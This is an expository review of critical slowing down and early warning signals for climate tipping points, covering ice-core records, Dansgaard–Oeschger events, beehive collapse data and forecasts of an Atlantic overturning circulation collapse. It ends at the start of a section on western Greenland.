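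Dakos et al. (2008) studied records of eight abrupt climate shifts in the past. They cut each record off just before the shift, removed the slow trend and measured the lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding window. It rose before all eight shifts. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a series that always rises, was 0.83 for the arrival of the ice caps, 0.80 for the end of the last ice age and 0.69 for the end of the Younger Dryas. For the other five it lay between 0.17 and 0.59. They suggested that slowing down might serve as a "universal early warning signal".

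Dakos and colleagues checked their eight trends against randomised records, and only the three strongest were very unlikely to be due to chance. Those three came from the most detailed records, with more than 450 values each. The researchers acknowledged that about half of the eight trends could have arisen by chance.

They then combined the eight P values by Fisher's method, which gives the chance of finding results at least this strong if none of the trends is real. The combined value was about 0.003. A low value shows only that at least some of the trends are probably real. For example, three P values of 0.01 and five of 0.3 combine to about 0.001, although the five weak results are not evidence of a trend on their own.

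Ditlevsen and Johnsen argued that autocorrelation and variance must both rise, and objected that in some of these records only autocorrelation did. The evidence is strongest for the end of the Younger Dryas. Lenton and colleagues re-examined three of the records with two methods and many settings, and found robust signs of slowing before that transition.

### The green Sahara and flickering

The North African record is the weakest of the eight. It consists of desert dust measurements from a sediment core taken off the west coast of Africa, with only about 30 values before the shift, spaced almost a century apart. Estimates from so few points are very uncertain. In a window of 15 values, the standard error of the autocorrelation is about 0.26.

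The autocorrelation was also negative, so high values tended to follow low ones. In the theory of critical slowing down, the lag-1 autocorrelation is e^(−αΔ), where α is the recovery rate and Δ is the time between samples, and this cannot be negative. A rise from one negative value to a less negative one therefore gives no information about α. Dakos and colleagues note that the samples may be too far apart to show how vegetation and monsoon rain interact.

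Another possible sign of an approaching shift is flickering, in which strong fluctuations push a system briefly into its other state and back before it shifts permanently. A green Sahara would then have dry spells that become longer or more frequent. If the two states differ by D and the system spends a share p of its time in the dry one, the jumps add p(1 − p)D² to the variance. This contribution grows more than fourfold as p rises from 5 to 30 per cent.

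Flickering, unlike slowing, can suggest that another state exists, because the system seems to enter it temporarily. But a run of droughts caused by ordinary weather could look the same, and samples a century apart would miss many dry spells that lasted only decades, so we cannot tell from the dust record whether the Sahara flickered.

### The Dansgaard–Oeschger warmings

A better test needs many shifts of the same kind. During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by 5 to 16.5 °C within a few decades, then cooled over centuries or millennia. These warmings are called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. The AMOC was probably weak or shut down in the cold phases and strong in the mild ones, so the events may show how it switches. The evidence comes mainly from oxygen isotopes in the ice, which researchers use to estimate past temperatures roughly.

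Ditlevsen and Johnsen analysed 17 of the warmings in NGRIP, an ice core from northern Greenland, and found that neither the variance nor the autocorrelation rose significantly before any of them. They concluded that fluctuations had caused the warmings and that forecasting such events might be "wishful thinking". The intervals between events also fit this explanation, since they follow the exponential distribution expected of random jumps.

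Other researchers thought the signal might be hidden. Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, found weak signals by averaging over the events as a group. According to Hummel and colleagues, the mathematician Martin Rypdal later showed that such an average gives no significant signal if it includes only the cold phases. In *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015), Rypdal instead looked at fast fluctuations. Because the warmings took only decades, a process that loses stability before them might also act over decades, and slower variations could mask it. Rypdal found significant signals before some of the events in fluctuations with periods of 40 to 60 years.

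In 2018 Niklas Boers applied this approach to a higher-resolution version of the record and found signals before most of the warmings. Hummel and colleagues, including Boers and Rypdal, repeated his analysis and then changed the significance test. Boers had tested the trends in the indicators by randomising the indicators themselves. Hummel and colleagues instead randomised the ice record within each cold phase and calculated the indicators from each artificial record in the same way as from the real one. The table shows how many of the 17 warmings had a significant rise in the indicators beforehand.

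| Analysis | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Johnsen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boers | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Boers's method, repeated | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| New test by Hummel and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the signals therefore depended on the test. If a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate is applied to 17 stable records, it will more often than not wrongly flag at least one. The five rises in variance are unlikely to be due to chance alone, which would produce even four or more less than 1 per cent of the time. The two rises in autocorrelation could be due to chance, which would produce two or more about one time in five. Stronger fluctuations without slower recovery could mean only that the weather had become more variable.

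Hummel and colleagues also compared four Greenland ice cores and found no event that followed a significant rise in the same indicator in all four. The GRIP core had no significant rise in variance or autocorrelation before any event, while the GISP2 core, drilled only 28 kilometres away, had a rise in autocorrelation before four events. The cores differ in snowfall, measurement method and time resolution, so a real signal could be missing from some of them, but a positive result from a single core is also weak evidence.

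The most consistent signals came before three warmings, including the Bølling–Allerød warming, for which Dakos and colleagues had found only a weak trend. The end of the Younger Dryas, one of the strongest cases for Dakos and colleagues, was not among the three. Hummel and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the idea that a bifurcation had caused the warmings.

The newest analysis points more firmly towards no signal. The usual method assumes that correlations fade exponentially with time, but in many climate records they fade more slowly, as a power of the time gap. Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue (2026), in *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series*, used a model with this longer memory to estimate whether the memory lengthened during each cold phase, while allowing the size of the fluctuations to change separately.

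They required a probability of at least 95 per cent that the memory had lengthened, but the highest value among the 17 phases was 90 per cent. The probability was above one half in ten phases, about as many as would be expected by chance.

Two earlier studies of the same events had found rising autocorrelation before five of the warmings. Both used models with constant noise strength, in which only slower recovery could make fluctuations grow. When Sørbye and colleagues let the noise strength vary in one of these models, the five signals disappeared. They found one new signal, in a phase with only 70 measurements, but dismissed it as spurious.

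Their method often misses true rises in short records. In simulations, it detected 29 per cent of them in records of 200 values, 53 per cent in records of 500 and 67 per cent in records of 1,000, with false alarms in fewer than 1 per cent of records without a rise. Most of the cold phases have fewer than 500 values, so a negative result for any one of them is weak evidence that no rise occurred.

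The 17 results are more informative together. Thirteen phases have at least 200 values, and if all thirteen had contained rises like the simulated ones, the chance of missing every one would be about 1 per cent. It is therefore unlikely that slowing preceded all the warmings, unless it was very slight, but it could have preceded a few of them.

### Volcanoes as a direct test

Variance and autocorrelation measure the climate's recovery from disturbances indirectly. A direct measure would time its recovery after repeated disturbances, and volcanic eruptions provide something close to this test. Large eruptions cool the climate for a few years, and their sulphate settles on the ice. *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Lohmann, 2025) uses 746 eruptions recorded in the NGRIP core. Averaging over many eruptions removes most of the unrelated weather.

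Lohmann divided each cold and mild phase into thirds and compared eruptions near the end of a phase with earlier ones. The sulphate deposit was the same throughout on average, so the climate received about the same push. He then measured the response in eight properties of the ice, including oxygen isotopes, dust and sea salt.

In the cold phases, all eight responded to eruptions in the same way early and late, so they showed no sign of slowing before the warmings. In the last third of the mild phases, before the abrupt coolings, three of the eight responded more strongly, and the response seemed to last about two years longer. But only 74 eruptions fell in that third, and the averages were too noisy to measure durations reliably.

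The variance of nearly all the properties rose before both warmings and coolings, which does not match the response to eruptions. Before the warmings, some of the rise could come from heavier snowfall, because thicker yearly layers preserve more of the fast fluctuations. Lohmann estimates that this would raise the variance by up to 8 per cent, less than the increase in most of the properties. Snowfall decreased before the coolings, which should have hidden part of a real rise. Dust was an exception, as it responded more slowly before the coolings but its variance did not rise.

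The coolings matter more for the present than the warmings because, as Hummel and colleagues point out, a future weakening of the AMOC would resemble a change from a mild phase to a cold one. They also report that a 2024 study of oxygen isotopes and dust from three ice cores found robust signals before the coolings. This is the most encouraging evidence in the Greenland record, but Lohmann finds no decisive confirmation that the usual signals are reliable for future tipping points.

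### The prosecutor's fallacy

All these tests use records that researchers chose because they contain an abrupt change. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings compare this with a criminal case that the California Supreme Court decided in 1968. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a person who matched. But in a large population several innocent people may match, so a small chance that an innocent person matches does not mean that a person who matches is probably guilty.

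The same confusion can arise with warning signals. Studies of past shifts measure how often a signal came first, but a forecaster needs to know how likely a shift is once a signal has appeared.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so no bifurcation was approaching, and 266 of 1,000 simulated populations collapsed by chance. The usual indicators, rising variance and autocorrelation, were more common before these collapses than in the full set of simulations, although the same process had produced them all.

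A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a stable system is pulled back towards its resting state in proportion to its distance from it, and tips if it moves four standard deviations away. An alarm sounds whenever it moves three standard deviations away. The system must pass three to reach four, so an alarm comes before every tipping event, and a researcher who collects only records that ended in tipping will find a hit rate of 100 per cent. But after an alarm, the system has only about a 4 per cent chance of reaching four before it returns to its resting state, so about 96 of every 100 alarms are false.

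Variance is misleading for the same reason. If the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.9, the average squared distance from the resting state over the last 50 values before tipping is about 2.6 times its normal level, even though the recovery rate has not changed. Leaving out the last ten values reduces the factor to about 1.2. Dakos and colleagues chose their cut-off points by eye but deliberately placed them early, which should have reduced this bias.

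Boettiger and Hastings do not think that cutting records earlier solves the problem, because the right place to cut depends on the unknown position of the resting state, and an early cut also removes part of a genuine signal. A method that fits the specific pattern of an approaching fold worked better. It gave no false detections in the 266 collapses, but they warn that even this method may not be immune to them. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they add that any unusually large excursion can look like a warning, whether or not the system then changes state.

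The bias makes signals look more common than they are, so it could explain some of the positive results, particularly if chance fluctuations caused the Greenland warmings. It cannot explain why several studies of those warmings found no signals.

Experiments avoid the problem because researchers keep every run, including those that did not end in collapse. Researchers have run such experiments on laboratory populations. *Resilience and Resource Management* describes a similar outdoor experiment, in which the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues altered the food web of a whole lake until its ecosystem shifted, and watched for signs beforehand. Detection is difficult even with good experiments. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, found that simple statistics such as variance could be unreliable even when the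 system matched the theory's assumptions.

### Lakes and beehives

Outside the laboratory, the results have been disappointing, as *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) reports for lakes. One likely reason is that only some kinds of abrupt ecosystem change involve critical slowing down.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) is especially useful because it covers honey bee colonies that survived as well as colonies that died. It uses measurements from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Beekeepers treated five against a parasitic mite and left the other five untreated. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the untreated ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November.

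The researchers first checked whether they should expect a signal. In three models of a bee colony, the size of a healthy colony falls steadily as the death rate rises, reaching zero at a critical rate. Recovery slows near that rate. But when they simulated one of the models, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days. A single year of data gave no lasting signal, however often they sampled it.

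In the real hives, variance and autocorrelation often rose, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in colonies that survived. Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by the area under its receiver operating curve, which is the chance that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen failing colony as more at risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute data |
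|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best indicator was a falling temperature, which requires no theory of tipping points. But with only ten hives, a useless indicator would typically score about 0.19 above or below 0.5, so even the score of 0.66 could be luck.

The alarms were no more useful. For each dataset, the researchers chose the mean-temperature threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms. With daily averages, alarms eventually went off for two of the four colonies that collapsed and for all six that survived. With the 20-minute data, they went off for all ten. Some alarms came weeks before a sharp change in hive temperature, but a beekeeper could not have used them to decide which colonies to save.

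Some reasons for this failure also apply to the climate. Hive temperature is an imperfect stand-in for the number of bees, and it sometimes stayed steady while a colony shrank. Climate researchers likewise use sea surface temperature as a stand-in for the strength of the AMOC. The fluctuations in the hives were also persistent, unlike the white noise the usual theory assumes, and the mite infestation may have worsened too quickly for the theory to hold.

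In the colony models, the population declines gradually to zero, whereas researchers generally expect an ice sheet or an ocean current to tip at a fold. A drop in the mean would therefore be a less obvious warning for the climate than for a hive. The bee study shows that a signal can appear as predicted and still fail to identify which systems will collapse, but it does not measure how often that would happen in the climate.

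*No warning for slow transitions* (2021) also points out that human activity is changing the climate much faster than natural forcing did before the ancient shifts in which researchers found signals. Oceans and ice caps respond slowly, so their recovery rates may be hard to estimate from modern records. Dakos and colleagues raised the same concern in 2008 and thought the method more promising for faster parts of the climate, such as regional wind patterns. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2008) press release on their study said that human influence was too fast to produce records long enough to test the climate as a whole.

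## Can a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation be foreseen?

Researchers have tried to foresee a collapse of the AMOC by analysing a century and a half of ocean temperatures and by making the circulation collapse in climate models. Direct measurements are of little use so far, because moored instruments, submarine cables and satellites have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. Its strength is about 17 sverdrups. It declined between 2004 and 2012, but the record is too short to show whether that was part of a trend. *Key drivers of large scale changes*, a review of research on the North Atlantic, cites an estimate that detecting a decline with 90 per cent confidence would take 29 to 67 years of such data, a length the record will reach between 2033 and 2071.

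Reconstructions of the circulation in earlier decades give conflicting results. According to *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025), sea levels suggest that the circulation weakened, while methods based on the density of water at the ocean's edges and on the heat exchanged between ocean and air find no significant trend. *Atlantic overturning*, an overview of the observations, says it is unclear whether the real circulation can flip between two states as it does in Stommel's model.

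### Fingerprints in temperature and salinity

Researchers extend the record with a fingerprint, a quantity that varies with the strength of the AMOC and has been measured for longer. The most common is the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre. This patch of ocean has cooled while almost all the rest of the world has warmed, and one explanation is that a weaker AMOC is bringing it less heat.

In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2021), Niklas Boers looked for signs of slowing recovery from disturbances in temperature and salinity fingerprints of the circulation. More persistent weather can raise the autocorrelation of a stable system, so Boers used a different indicator, which Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues describe in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024). It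 is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes from one measurement to the next, plotted against the values they started from. For a system that follows the AR(1) equation, the slope is φ − 1. It is −1 if a disturbance dies out before the next measurement, and it rises to 0 at a threshold. The fit allows the persistence of the weather to vary over time, so a change in the weather is less likely to look like a loss of stability.

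Boers found significant signs of slowing. The salinity fingerprints add to the evidence because they do not depend on the temperature of the subpolar gyre, which can change for other reasons. Boers did not estimate when a collapse might happen.

### A date from a fold model

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated a date for the collapse from monthly sea surface temperatures in the subpolar gyre from 1870 to 2020, taken from the HadISST dataset. They removed the seasonal cycle, then subtracted twice the global average warming because this region should warm faster than the globe as a whole. A factor of 2 gave the best match to more direct estimates of the circulation, which show a decline of 3 sverdrups between 1957 and 2004.

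They treated the result, X, as a system approaching a fold:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dW

Here λ is the control parameter (negative now and zero at the threshold), m is the value of X at the threshold, and A sets the time scale. The stable state is X = m + √(|λ|/A), and its recovery rate is α = 2√(A|λ|).

Nobody has a long record of the fresh water entering the North Atlantic, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did not specify what λ stands for. They assumed that it was constant until some year and has moved towards zero in a straight line since then. The variance v of the fluctuations is σ²/(2α), which gives

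A|λ| = α²/4 = (σ²/4v)²

They calculated the right-hand side in a moving window and fitted a straight line to it. In the best fit, the approach to collapse began in 1924, when the recovery rate was about 3.06 per year, and the line reaches zero 133 years later, in 2057.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's second method, maximum likelihood, needs no window. It finds the parameter values that make the whole sequence of measurements most probable, and it puts the tipping time in 2065. To estimate the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 records with the fitted equation and calculated a tipping date from each, which gave a 95 per cent interval of 2037 to 2109. This interval accounts for chance fluctuations but assumes that the equation is right, and they acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger.

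The table shows how the estimate from the second method has changed, and how it depends on the amount of global warming they subtract.

| Version | Tipping year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| As first published, July 2023 | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| Corrected, August 2025 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Corrected, subtracting global warming once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
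| Corrected, subtracting it three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

The first row comes from the Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen preprint, and ScienceBlog reported the interval in the second. *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) traced the eight-year shift to an error in their code. Subtracting the warming once instead of twice makes a much larger change, delaying the date by 58 years.

The signal behind these dates is small. With the fitted values, the variance in the last 50-year window of the record, centred on 1995, should be 46 per cent higher than before 1924, and the correlation between one month and the next should have risen from 0.77 to 0.84. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculate that a 50-year window can reliably reveal the rise in variance only after λ has covered more than half the distance to the threshold. Near the threshold, the average wait for a random fluctuation to tip the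 system is less than 50 years. On their figures, a warning is possible only between about 1998 and 2037.

The date also depends on the assumption of a fold. Lohmann points out that in several simple models of the AMOC, the present state becomes unstable at a Hopf bifurcation before it reaches the fold. In that case, the straight line should go through the recovery rates, not their squares. A line through the fitted rates for 1924 and 1995 reaches zero around 2148 instead of 2057.

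### How far the dates spread

Ben-Yami and colleagues, including Boers, tested such forecasts on artificial records for which they knew the right answer. The first set came from a system with no threshold, to which they added a declining trend and increasingly persistent weather. The maximum likelihood method gave a tipping date for every record. Extrapolating the autocorrelation gave one for about three quarters of the records, and extrapolating Boers's indicator gave one for about half. We would expect half for a system of constant stability, because the estimated trend would rise by chance in half the records.

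They then used records from a system that really was approaching a fold. The maximum likelihood method gave the best dates of the three methods when every assumption held, but its dates were too early when the noise became more persistent or when the records came from a two-variable version of Stommel's model. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had taken their equation's close fit to the observed temperatures as support for it. But the equation fitted the records from Stommel's model about equally well, even though the dates were too early.

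The third test used real temperatures. Ships measured the ocean at few places in the early decades, so the makers of each dataset fill the gaps, usually aiming to get the average right. The method used for HadISST damps the fluctuations where data are scarce, so the variance rises as coverage improves. Ben-Yami and colleagues compared HadISST with two other filled datasets and one that leaves the gaps unfilled. The variance rose over the whole period only in HadISST, and they conclude that nobody can determine the true trend in variance before the 1970s.

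The tipping dates for the fingerprint that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used ranged from the 2000s with the HadISST dataset to the 3000s with ERSSTv5. Other fingerprints gave some dates later than the year 4700. A third dataset, HadCRUT5, comes in 200 versions that represent the uncertainty in the measurements. Their dates spread over thousands of years, and for some fingerprints almost a quarter of the versions gave no tipping date. Ben-Yami and colleagues summarise the range as 2050 to infinity. The later correction of eight years does not change that conclusion.

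They also doubt that the fitted equation describes the AMOC. The equation's recovery time is about four months, whereas the circulation in climate models varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. The shorter time may reflect how fast surface water loses heat to the air more than it reflects the deep circulation. The assumption of steady forcing is also weak, because air pollution has probably offset some of the AMOC's recent weakening, and the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration would keep rising linearly only if fossil fuel use grew rapidly.

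The subpolar gyre might also tip without the wider AMOC. *Key drivers of large scale changes* puts the likelihood of an abrupt cooling there at 45.5 per cent in one generation of climate models and 36.4 per cent in the next. If the gyre's temperature starts to recover more slowly from disturbances, that could be a warning of this smaller event.

Ben-Yami and colleagues object to using the trend in Boers's indicator to predict the date of a collapse, because this requires assuming that a tipping point lies ahead. They do not dispute that recovery has slowed. An earlier analysis led by Ben-Yami allowed for uncertainties in the data and still found a significant trend in the indicator.

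### Answers since 2024

*Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* questions the earlier inference that slowing means a threshold is approaching. Vanessa Skiba, one of its authors, recommends a Bayesian approach in a statement from AWI, Germany's polar research institute. The researcher first states how probable the tipping point seems without the signal, then updates that probability according to how often the signal would appear with and without a tipping point. Suppose the initial probability is 20 per cent, and slowing would appear in 80 per cent of cases with a threshold near and 30 per cent of cases without one. Observing slowing then raises the probability to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24), or 40 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 30 per cent, which is hard to estimate because it has to cover every other cause of slowing.

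*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) defends the warning. It identifies slowing in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and climate models, and in the models this slowing agrees with a physical measure of stability. The observed slowing matches only simulations that warm beyond the Paris Agreement goal. The paper concludes that the AMOC is too stable in the models and could tip much earlier in reality. That is plausible, but changes in data coverage could also have caused the mismatch by exaggerating the observed signal.

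Evidence from outside the temperature datasets is therefore valuable. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* uses records from the shells of clams and other bivalves. These records don't depend on how many ships were measuring. The paper finds that the region lost stability in the early 20th century and again recently. The AMOC did not collapse after the earlier episode, so such a signal can appear and then fade.

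### Collapses caused by fresh water

Held and Kleinen found signs of slower recovery from disturbances before a simulated collapse, but in a simplified model. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) added fresh water to a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere and ocean, and found rising variance and autocorrelation before the circulation collapsed. These signals appeared up to 250 years before the collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, and their statistical significance varied with latitude.

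van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, produced the first collapse in the Community Earth System Model (CESM). The usual statistical signals depended on which period before the collapse they analysed. They proposed watching the fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, at 34° south.

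Upper water flows into the Atlantic at its southern boundary and deep water flows out. If the inflow is saltier than the outflow, the AMOC removes fresh water from the basin. A weaker AMOC then removes less, which drives the salt-advection feedback. The freshwater transport is negative when the AMOC exports fresh water. In the simulation it reached a minimum before the collapse, and the 2024 paper proposes this minimum as the warning signal. Reanalyses, which combine observations with a model, suggest that the real AMOC is moving towards tipping.

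*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) estimated when the circulation might collapse. It found that salinity near the Atlantic's southern boundary best predicted the timing of a collapse simulated in the climate model CESM, and applied this result to reanalyses. The estimated collapse time has a mean of 2050 and an 80 per cent range of 2037 to 2064, with a 59 per cent chance (plus or minus 17) of collapse before 2050. Taken literally, the range implies a 90 per cent chance of collapse by 2064. The estimate assumes that the real ocean will behave like CESM, in which the circulation collapsed only when the added fresh water reached about 65 times Greenland's present melt rate.

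In several climate models, the strength of the overturning gives no warning of a collapse, so researchers have to watch other quantities. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* finds that before simulated collapses, variability falls in about as many regions as it rises. Historical temperature and salinity records are similarly mixed, with warning signals in places plausibly linked to the overturning and falling variability nearby. Researchers who choose a region after seeing the data can therefore find either a warning or its opposite, so they have to use a model to choose the region beforehand.

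A sudden physical change might be easier to recognise than a statistical trend. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated the ocean with grid cells a tenth of a degree wide, fine enough to represent the Gulf Stream well. As the AMOC weakened, the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras, on the US east coast, gradually moved north, then jumped 219 kilometres within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites show a significant northward trend there from 1993 to 2024, which is indirect evidence that the real AMOC is weakening. A jump would be a more specific warning than this trend, but the evidence for it here comes from one simulation without an interactive atmosphere.

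### Collapse or persistence under greenhouse warming

Greenhouse gases change both the ocean's heat and its fresh water, so a collapse caused by added fresh water alone may be a poor guide to one caused by greenhouse warming. In 2026 van Westen and colleagues ran CESM with rising greenhouse gases. They added a constant 0.45 sverdrups of fresh water because the model is otherwise too stable, and this weakened its AMOC to about 13 sverdrups. The first three runs in the table follow standard emissions scenarios, and the others raise carbon dioxide at a constant rate.

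| Forcing | Result | Global warming at the onset of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Low emissions (RCP2.6) | Weakens, then recovers | none |
| Intermediate emissions (RCP4.5) | Collapse begins about 2110 | 2.2 °C |
| High emissions (RCP8.5) | Collapse begins about 2060 | 2.8 °C |
| CO₂ rising 0.5 parts per million a year | Stable up to 5.5 °C | none |
| CO₂ rising 2.5 parts per million a year | Collapse | 2.0 °C |
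| CO₂ rising 5 parts per million a year | Collapse | 2.0 °C |

Fast warming makes the surface water of the North Atlantic lighter more quickly than the water below, so it can no longer sink, whereas slow warming gives the deep water time to adjust. Evaporation also makes the Atlantic saltier, and retreating sea ice exposes new areas where water can sink. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has recently risen by about 2.6 parts per million a year.

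Van Westen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that divides the Atlantic into five boxes. With no warming, the circulation loses its stable state at a freshwater input of 0.486 sverdrups. With 5 °C of warming over the northern box, this threshold falls to 0.342. A constant input of 0.40 therefore starts below the threshold and ends above it, so the circulation collapses however slowly the warming comes. The rate of warming matters if each degree of ocean warming reduces the freshwater input by 0.0325 sverdrups. If the air warms by 0.01 °C a year, the ocean keeps up and eventually warms by 3.04 °C, which lowers the input to 0.30, below the threshold, and the circulation survives. If the air warms by 0.05 °C a year, the threshold falls faster than the input, and the circulation collapses before the ocean has warmed enough to prevent it.

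The result depends on the freshwater correction. With a correction of 0.18 sverdrups instead of 0.45, the AMOC in CESM recovered under intermediate emissions. Van Westen and colleagues defend the larger value because the real AMOC is probably closer to its threshold than the AMOC in the uncorrected model. They also warn that freshwater transport at 34° south, the indicator they used earlier, is a valid measure of stability only when the ocean is near equilibrium, which it is not under present warming.

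Other models suggest that the AMOC will persist, at least this century. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker and colleagues examined 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse gas or freshwater forcing and found that the AMOC weakened but survived. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep pulling deep water to the surface, and an equal amount has to sink somewhere. Unless a strong overturning develops in the Pacific, some of it must sink in the Atlantic. In *Author Correction*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) define collapse as a weakening to below 6 sverdrups and judge it unlikely in the 21st century.

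Simulations that run past 2100 are less reassuring. In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, Drijfhout and colleagues studied simulations that continue for centuries. All the models reached a very weak state under high emissions, and some did under intermediate or low emissions. Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025) corrected the paper's closing estimates of how many simulations were heading for a shutdown in *Corrigendum*.

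A very weak AMOC has not necessarily tipped, however. Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026), in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, ran the EC-Earth3 model under high emissions until 2300, with and without meltwater from Greenland. The meltwater reached 0.09 sverdrups by 2100 and more than 0.3 by 2300. It added little weakening this century, about 0.9 sverdrups per century on average, but by 2300 the AMOC had weakened to about 3.5 sverdrups with it and 7.5 without it.

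By many definitions, 3.5 sverdrups is close to a collapse, but the decline with meltwater was proportional to total carbon emissions and did not suddenly accelerate. When Mehling and colleagues lowered carbon dioxide to its 2015 level over 170 years and stopped the meltwater, the circulation returned to about 20 sverdrups within another 50 years. Seven of eight other models also recovered fully after carbon dioxide rose and fell, though those simulations left out Greenland's meltwater. EC-Earth3 has a realistic AMOC strength and, as in observations, exports fresh water at the southern boundary, so that export does not guarantee a collapse under warming.

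Part of the disagreement may come from processes that some models represent poorly. Lohmann lists several that could stabilise the AMOC, including Antarctic meltwater, Indian Ocean warming and slower melting in Greenland once the AMOC weakens. In EC-Earth3, the Arctic Ocean became the main source of the AMOC's deep water by 2100.

### The chance of a collapse

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report considers an AMOC collapse this century very unlikely, according to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen. The IPCC uses that term for a probability of at most 10 per cent. The AMOC did not collapse abruptly before 2100 in any of the latest generation of models it assessed. But the IPCC lowered its confidence in this judgement from high to medium, partly because the models leave out Greenland's meltwater. The experiment with EC-Earth3 suggests that this omission matters less than the IPCC feared, at least before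 2100.

A probability of collapse should also allow for chance, since runs of one model under the same emissions can end differently. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten simulations from a NASA model under an intermediate-emissions scenario. The AMOC stayed relatively strong in eight and became much weaker in two. With so few runs, the model's true rate of collapse could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

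Estimating the probability of a collapse precisely by counting collapses in simulations requires a great many runs. If the true probability is p, the relative error after N runs is √((1 − p)/(pN)). For a probability of one in a thousand, an error of 20 per cent requires about 25,000 runs, which is far too many for a detailed climate model.

Rare-event algorithms reduce the number of simulations needed to estimate the probability of collapse by concentrating on the runs that come closest to it. One of them, Trajectory-Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, might start with 100 simulations of the same century and score each by how close it comes to collapse. It discards the run with the lowest peak score, copies one of the others up to the moment it passed that score, and continues the copy with new random weather. Each replacement multiplies the estimated probability by 0.99. If all 100 runs have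 collapsed after 300 replacements, the estimate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

The score determines how well the algorithm works. The ideal score is the committor, the probability that the circulation in a run will collapse before the time limit, given its present state. Jacques-Dumas, van Westen and Dijkstra (2024), in *Estimation of AMOC transition probabilities using a machine learning based rare-event algorithm*, trained a program to estimate the committor from the simulations, and obtained correct probabilities for a wide range of settings in a box model. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) applied the algorithm to more detailed models. The algorithm often failed to produce any estimate when the score was the strength of the AMOC. Two simulated oceans with equally strong circulations can have different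 chances of collapse, depending on how their salt and heat are distributed.

Du Plessis and colleagues cite a rare-event estimate of a 0.15 probability of partial collapse within 100 years in a box model. They also describe estimates under emissions scenarios from PlaSim-LSG, a coarse model of the atmosphere and ocean. The 0.15 is not comparable with the IPCC's 10 per cent, because it includes partial collapses and comes from a model that does not simulate the atmosphere.

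## Do observations of ice and forests show a loss of stability?

The evidence that the AMOC is losing stability comes largely from indirect measures such as sea surface temperature. Researchers can observe ice and forests more directly, using ice cores and satellites, and have reported slowing recovery in western Greenland, the Amazon rainforest and the South American monsoon. Such claims can be checked against the case of Arctic summer sea ice, which scientists listed as a tipping element in 2008 but removed in later assessments.

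### Western Greenland

Summer warmth melts some of the snow on top of the ice sheet. The water seeps down and refreezes as a clear layer, so an ice core records how much snow melted each year. *Predicting Instabilities in Transient Landforms and Interconnected Ecosystems* (2025) uses a yearly melt record since 1675, combined from several cores in central-western Greenland.

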